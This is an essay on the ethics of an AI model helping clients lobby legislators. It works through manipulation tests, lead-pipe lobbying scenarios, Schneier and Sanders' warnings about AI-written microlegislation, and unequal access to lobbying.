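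Lobbyists' professional codes give more direct guidance. Under the American League of Lobbyists' code of ethics, members were to be truthful with officials, correct significant errors promptly and avoid undermining public trust in government. Canada's code for registered lobbyists also prohibits them from putting officials in a conflict of interest. Neither code requires a lobbyist to argue the other side's case. These codes are a sensible model for an assistant, which can write a one-sided memo that is still honest.

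### A stricter standard or a different one?

Persuading an official does not need a stricter standard than persuading a voter, because some common tactics that are wrong with a voter are acceptable with an official.

| Tactic | With a voter | With a legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out that she would personally make money from a law | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Offering something for her vote | Vote-buying | Acceptable from a whip offering a lawful concession |
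| Threatening to publicise how she voted | Intimidation | Ordinary accountability |
| Compiling her political positions without asking her | Intrusive | Acceptable for votes and speeches |
| Lying about what a bill does | Wrong | Wrong |

The standard is therefore stricter about self-interest, because a legislator's vote is not hers to use for her own profit. It is looser about bargaining, pressure and research, because she has chosen a public job and has to answer for how she does it. Honesty matters equally in both cases.

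A lie to a pivotal member does more harm than a lie to one voter, so an assistant should check its claims more carefully when the audience is a pivotal member, but it need not allow fewer kinds of argument. Before a close vote, it should trace every figure in a memo to its source, even if it would have let a loose phrase pass in a leaflet. Susser and colleagues similarly say that manipulation in politics calls for a more vigorous response than manipulation in shopping, though they mainly have citizens' decisions in mind.

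### Five tests and their failures

Before helping with an appeal to a legislator, an assistant should ask what evidence supports it and what the legislator is likely to conclude from it. Asking only whether the appeal is true can miss a misleading omission. A lobbyist could truthfully tell a member that a bill regulates a factory with 900 workers in her district, but leave out that it affects only 12 of them. She would probably come away with a false belief about the bill's effect. Truth is also a poor test for forecasts. A charity's estimate that a bill will prevent 300 illnesses is neither true nor false yet, but the charity may have good grounds for it.

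One possible test is whether an appeal gives the official a reason that bears on their public duty. This test rightly rules out reminding a member that a new railway would raise the value of their own house. But it would also rule out much of the bargaining by which legislatures pass laws, such as Anna Paulina Luna's deal on voter identification before the farm bill rule vote.

*Could the client make the appeal openly?* This is an imperfect test. People negotiating a compromise often need privacy, because a member may consider an idea that she would have to reject if her allies heard about it too soon. And a violent threat is still wrong when someone posts it in public. Dowding and Oprea, who study manipulation in politics and public policy, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. For lobbying, the test might be whether a letter would still work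 if the member knew how and why the client had written it. Confidential talks would usually pass. But an accurate letter could fail without being manipulative, if a member who dislikes AI threw it away on learning that a model had drafted it.

*Does the official know who is asking?* A worker who reports that her employer falsifies safety records may have good reason to stay anonymous. Even a sender whose identity is known can hide what he wants. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, by security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to people who cared about privacy, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it, and they wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

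An assistant can't decide where to stop helping just by asking whether a tactic relies on fear or private weakness. An engineer who warns that a dam may burst is right to frighten the member responsible for it, and a member's fear of losing her seat is part of how voters control her. Charm and guilt can work on people with no particular weakness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists both among the tactics someone might turn to after reasons have failed.

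An assistant can rarely apply these tests by reading the text alone. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, depending on why someone says it. The assistant also needs to consider what the client has said about the message's purpose, recipient and sender.

An assistant should stop helping if a request depends on deceiving a legislator or exploiting a private weakness. If an appeal seems irrelevant to the legislator's duty, needs secrecy or lacks a named sender, the assistant should ask why, because there may be an innocent reason.

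### Six requests

Suppose a state bill would make landlords replace lead pipes in 40,000 rented homes. A children's charity supports it and a landlords' association opposes it. Either might ask an assistant for any of the following.

An assistant should help fully with drafting testimony for a committee hearing, because the client will speak under its own name, in public, where opponents can answer and members can ask questions. The assistant should also tell the client which claims are weakest, because a legislator may notice the weaknesses.

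A critic could say that the assistant is helping to present only part of the evidence to people who have little time to find the rest. The assistant can reduce this problem by telling the client about important contrary evidence and refusing to say there is none. It doesn't have to put the opponents' case into the client's testimony, because the opponents can testify too.

An assistant should rank undecided members by their public votes when a lobbyist asks. It should also say how uncertain the ranking is, since voting records are a poor guide to which members are most likely to break with their party. Lobbyists have long made such lists, and members cast these votes in public so that people can judge them.

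In their January 2023 essay *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders worried about a system that finds and exploits the weakest points in policymaking. A critic might see this list as the first step toward one. Whether the assistant should help depends largely on how the client wants to rank members. Sorting them by their past votes on housing helps the client find people who might agree with it. The assistant should refuse to sort them by debt, illness or loneliness, because that would help the client find people it could pressure.

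If a client asks for a different honest letter to each member, the assistant should agree, provided the client signs every letter and someone reads each one before it goes out. A rural member may need to know about old farmhouses in her district, while a city member needs figures for blocks of flats. Both kinds of information concern the same bill and bear on the members' duties.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies manipulative uses of AI, treats tailoring to an individual as making manipulation more troubling. But it separates tailoring from hidden aims and from exploiting vulnerabilities, and an honest letter about local pipes need not involve either.

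The better objection is that 150 letters can each be honest and still mislead the legislature as a whole. If each member reads only about the benefits she cares about most, they may all miss what the bill costs. The assistant should therefore put the same short summary of the bill in every letter, with its total cost and who would pay it. Members may well compare their letters, so the assistant can also write them with that in mind.

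An assistant should stop helping when a client wants to tell two members incompatible things. Suppose the charity wants to write to a member who worries about cost that the work will cost landlords $20 million in total, and to a member who worries about employment that it will create 4,000 jobs for a year at $60,000 each. Each letter looks plausible by itself, but they can't both be right, because the wages alone would come to $240 million, twelve times the supposed total.

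The assistant should decline to write the pair of letters and offer to work out which figure is wrong. It is well placed to notice the conflict if one client requests both letters in the same conversation, but would probably miss it if the client asked for them in separate conversations.

Legislators often agree on vague wording in a bill because each side reads it differently, but both sides can see the wording and argue about what it means. A member who receives a false figure in a private letter doesn't know there is anything to argue about.

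An assistant should refuse to write letters in the names of invented constituents, or of real people who haven't agreed. If a housing charity asks for such letters, the assistant can offer to draft an appeal asking its supporters to write, with questions that help them describe their own homes. Schneier and Sanders draw a similar line in *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (2023), where they say that if a text expresses a real person's intent, it shouldn't matter whether she had help from an AI.

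A client that has a poll showing 70% support for the bill should send the member the poll, even if it believes invented letters would only speak for tenants who are too busy to write. She could learn what tenants think from the poll, whereas the letters would also mislead her into believing that hundreds of them had cared enough to write. The assistant shouldn't refuse every request for invented letters. A legislator's office might want some to train its staff to recognise forgeries, and the assistant could write them and label them clearly as samples.

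If a client lobbying on lead pipes says it wants to pressure a member with their family troubles, the assistant should refuse to search for them as well as to write the threatening message. This holds even if everything it might find is in public court records, because a son's addiction or a messy divorce has no bearing on lead pipes and the client has said it would use the information as leverage.

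Facts about an official's family are sometimes relevant. If the member's husband owns 200 of the rented homes, the public should know before she votes. An assistant can help the client search property and financial records for such a conflict of interest and report it openly or to an ethics committee. It should not help the client privately offer to keep the conflict secret in exchange for her vote, because that is blackmail even when the fact is relevant.

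### Who gains when lobbying gets cheaper

Each of these requests can look different when thousands of clients make it, and Schneier and Sanders have concentrated on requests at that scale. Their *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published in March 2023, describes a system with three parts. A language model writes huge numbers of small amendments and predicts which ones a reader would overlook. An economic model estimates how much each would be worth to a client. A third program works out whom to lobby to get the best ones passed.

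They call these amendments "microlegislation", a term they take from the political scientist Amy McKay. She studied 564 amendments to the 2009 US health care bill and the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. By their account, she found that some lobbyists' comments turned directly into amendments, and that an amendment's chances rose when the groups had given money to senators on the committee.

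The Washington Times (2023) called the warning largely theoretical because Schneier and Sanders had not seen any lobbying firm use such a system. Lobbyists can now buy software that drafts amendments and forecasts whether bills will pass, but there seems to be no public case of anyone combining all three parts as the essay describes.

If a client asks for an amendment that helps its industry, the assistant should write it. But the essay points to a request that an assistant should treat with care, which is for wording that members won't notice. A client who asks for this wants the assistant to help bypass the members' judgement. The assistant should instead offer a clear amendment with a plain note on who would benefit. Such a note would have helped members reading the farm bill's clause on pesticide labels.

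Schneier and Sanders accepted that AI might bring skilled lobbying within reach of people who can't afford it, but they expected the powerful to gain more. Even the best strategy needs money and people with access to legislators, and a model supplies neither. In the reader comments under the essay *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Moshe Yudkowsky asked whether it would really be bad for private citizens to have the power that lobbying groups have. Clive Robinson answered that AI might give citizens the lobbyists' eloquence, but not the resources behind it.

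They could both be partly right. Suppose a charity can prepare properly for one meeting with a legislator each month, and an industry group can prepare for 50. With AI, the charity can prepare for 4 and the industry group for 100. The ratio has fallen from 50:1 to 25:1, but the industry group's lead has grown from 49 meetings to 96. If the two sides are fighting over one bill, the charity's three extra meetings may matter most. If the industry group spreads its extra meetings over bills that no charity is following, it gains more.

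Lobbying is already very unequal in at least one field. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted each pairing of a federal lobbyist with a client on AI issues in 2025 and found that the client was a corporation or a corporate trade group in 82% of the pairings. This figure describes lobbying about AI policy, not lobbying with AI, but it shows how few of the participants in a policy debate may represent anyone else.

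By 2025 Schneier and Sanders were placing more weight on the possible benefits. In their book *Rewiring Democracy*, they imagine every legislator with an AI assistant that helps her negotiate with many colleagues at once. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a critical review, argues that the book lists AI products without assessing how well they work, and that remedies such as "transparency" are too vague to help. The first criticism matters because there is much less evidence that AI can change legislators' votes than there is description of how it might.

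The second criticism is less fair to their earlier essays, which contain specific proposals. Within days of a meeting, lobbyists would have to publish a short summary of what they asked for and why they think it serves the general interest. Organisations that benefit when AI is used to impersonate constituents would face heavier penalties. Legislatures would pass fewer giant bills that members have to accept whole, and people would get paid leave and childcare so they could testify in person.

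An assistant can't reduce wealthy clients' advantage in lobbying by refusing to help them. At most, it could avoid adding to that advantage by giving a tenant with a free account the same care as a company with a large contract. The AI company has more options, since it sets prices and could offer good tools to small charities and to legislators' own staff.

### What the assistant can't know or control

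The assistant usually can't verify who its client is or whether what the client says is true. Someone who says she works for a children's charity may work for a pipe manufacturer, and a campaign that says 500 residents have agreed to send letters may have asked none of them. Demanding proof from everyone would mostly burden honest clients, because dishonest ones can forge it.

The assistant can often choose a form of help that is more useful to honest clients than to dishonest ones. For the 500 residents, it can write a template with gaps where each resident describes her own pipes and says what she wants. A campaign with real supporters can send them the template, but a forger would have to invent 500 stories, and the assistant can refuse to help with that.

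Refusal may also just move the work elsewhere, since a client can turn to another company's assistant, a model on its own computer or a human consultant. Campaigns sent millions of fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, before language models could write good ones, so an assistant that refuses to forge letters may prevent very few forgeries.

The argument that a client could get the same help elsewhere is stronger for some requests than for others. It favours helping with a borderline request, such as one to rank undecided members, because refusing achieves little and inconveniences someone who is probably honest. It does not justify helping with blackmail. Refusing can still do some good in that case, because it delays the client and may make an employee who typed the request reconsider.

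An assistant that serves people of every political view shouldn't help more or less depending on whether it likes the cause. It should write testimony for a landlords' association as well as it would for a charity, and refuse questions about a legislator's divorce from either. Developers can test this by swapping the client and the side of the bill while keeping the rest of the request the same. They should compare the quality of the drafts as well as the number of refusals, since an assistant could help both sides but write a weaker memo for one.

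A critic could reply that equal help is not neutral when one side starts with far more money, or when a bill would take away someone's rights. Unequal money is a good argument for disclosure laws and better-staffed legislatures, but a poor reason for an assistant to write worse memos for landlords, because it would have to guess who deserves to win. An assistant can refuse to help with a bill that would cancel elections or imprison the opposition, whichever party proposes it, because the bill would take away other people's means of opposing it. Such bills are rare, and an assistant that often thinks it has found one is probably judging whether the cause deserves to win.
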